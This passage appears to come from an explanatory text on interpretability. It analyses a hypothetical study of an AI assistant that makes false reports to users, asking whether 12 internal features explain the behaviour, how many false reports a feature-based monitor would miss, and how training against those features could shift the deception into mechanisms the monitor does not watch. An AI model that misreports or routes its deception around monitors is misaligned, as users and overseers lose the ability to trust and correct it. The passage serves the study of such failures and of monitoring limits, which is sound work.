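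If the developer had also claimed that nothing else drives the behavior, the released result would refute that claim, because the assistant still made 216 of the 400 false reports without the normal values of these features. The cause could be other features, the error term at layer 20, or parts of the model that bypass that layer. Swapping in error terms from prompts with patient users would help the analyst tell these possibilities apart.

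A monitor that watches the 12 features would probably miss the 60 false reports (15% of the total) in which those features are barely active. The table gives no false alarm rate, so it can't show whether the monitor would be practical.

The developer might then train the assistant to keep the 12 features inactive. After this training, the developer would have to remeasure every entry, because the assistant could learn to make all its false reports in whatever way it already makes the other 216.
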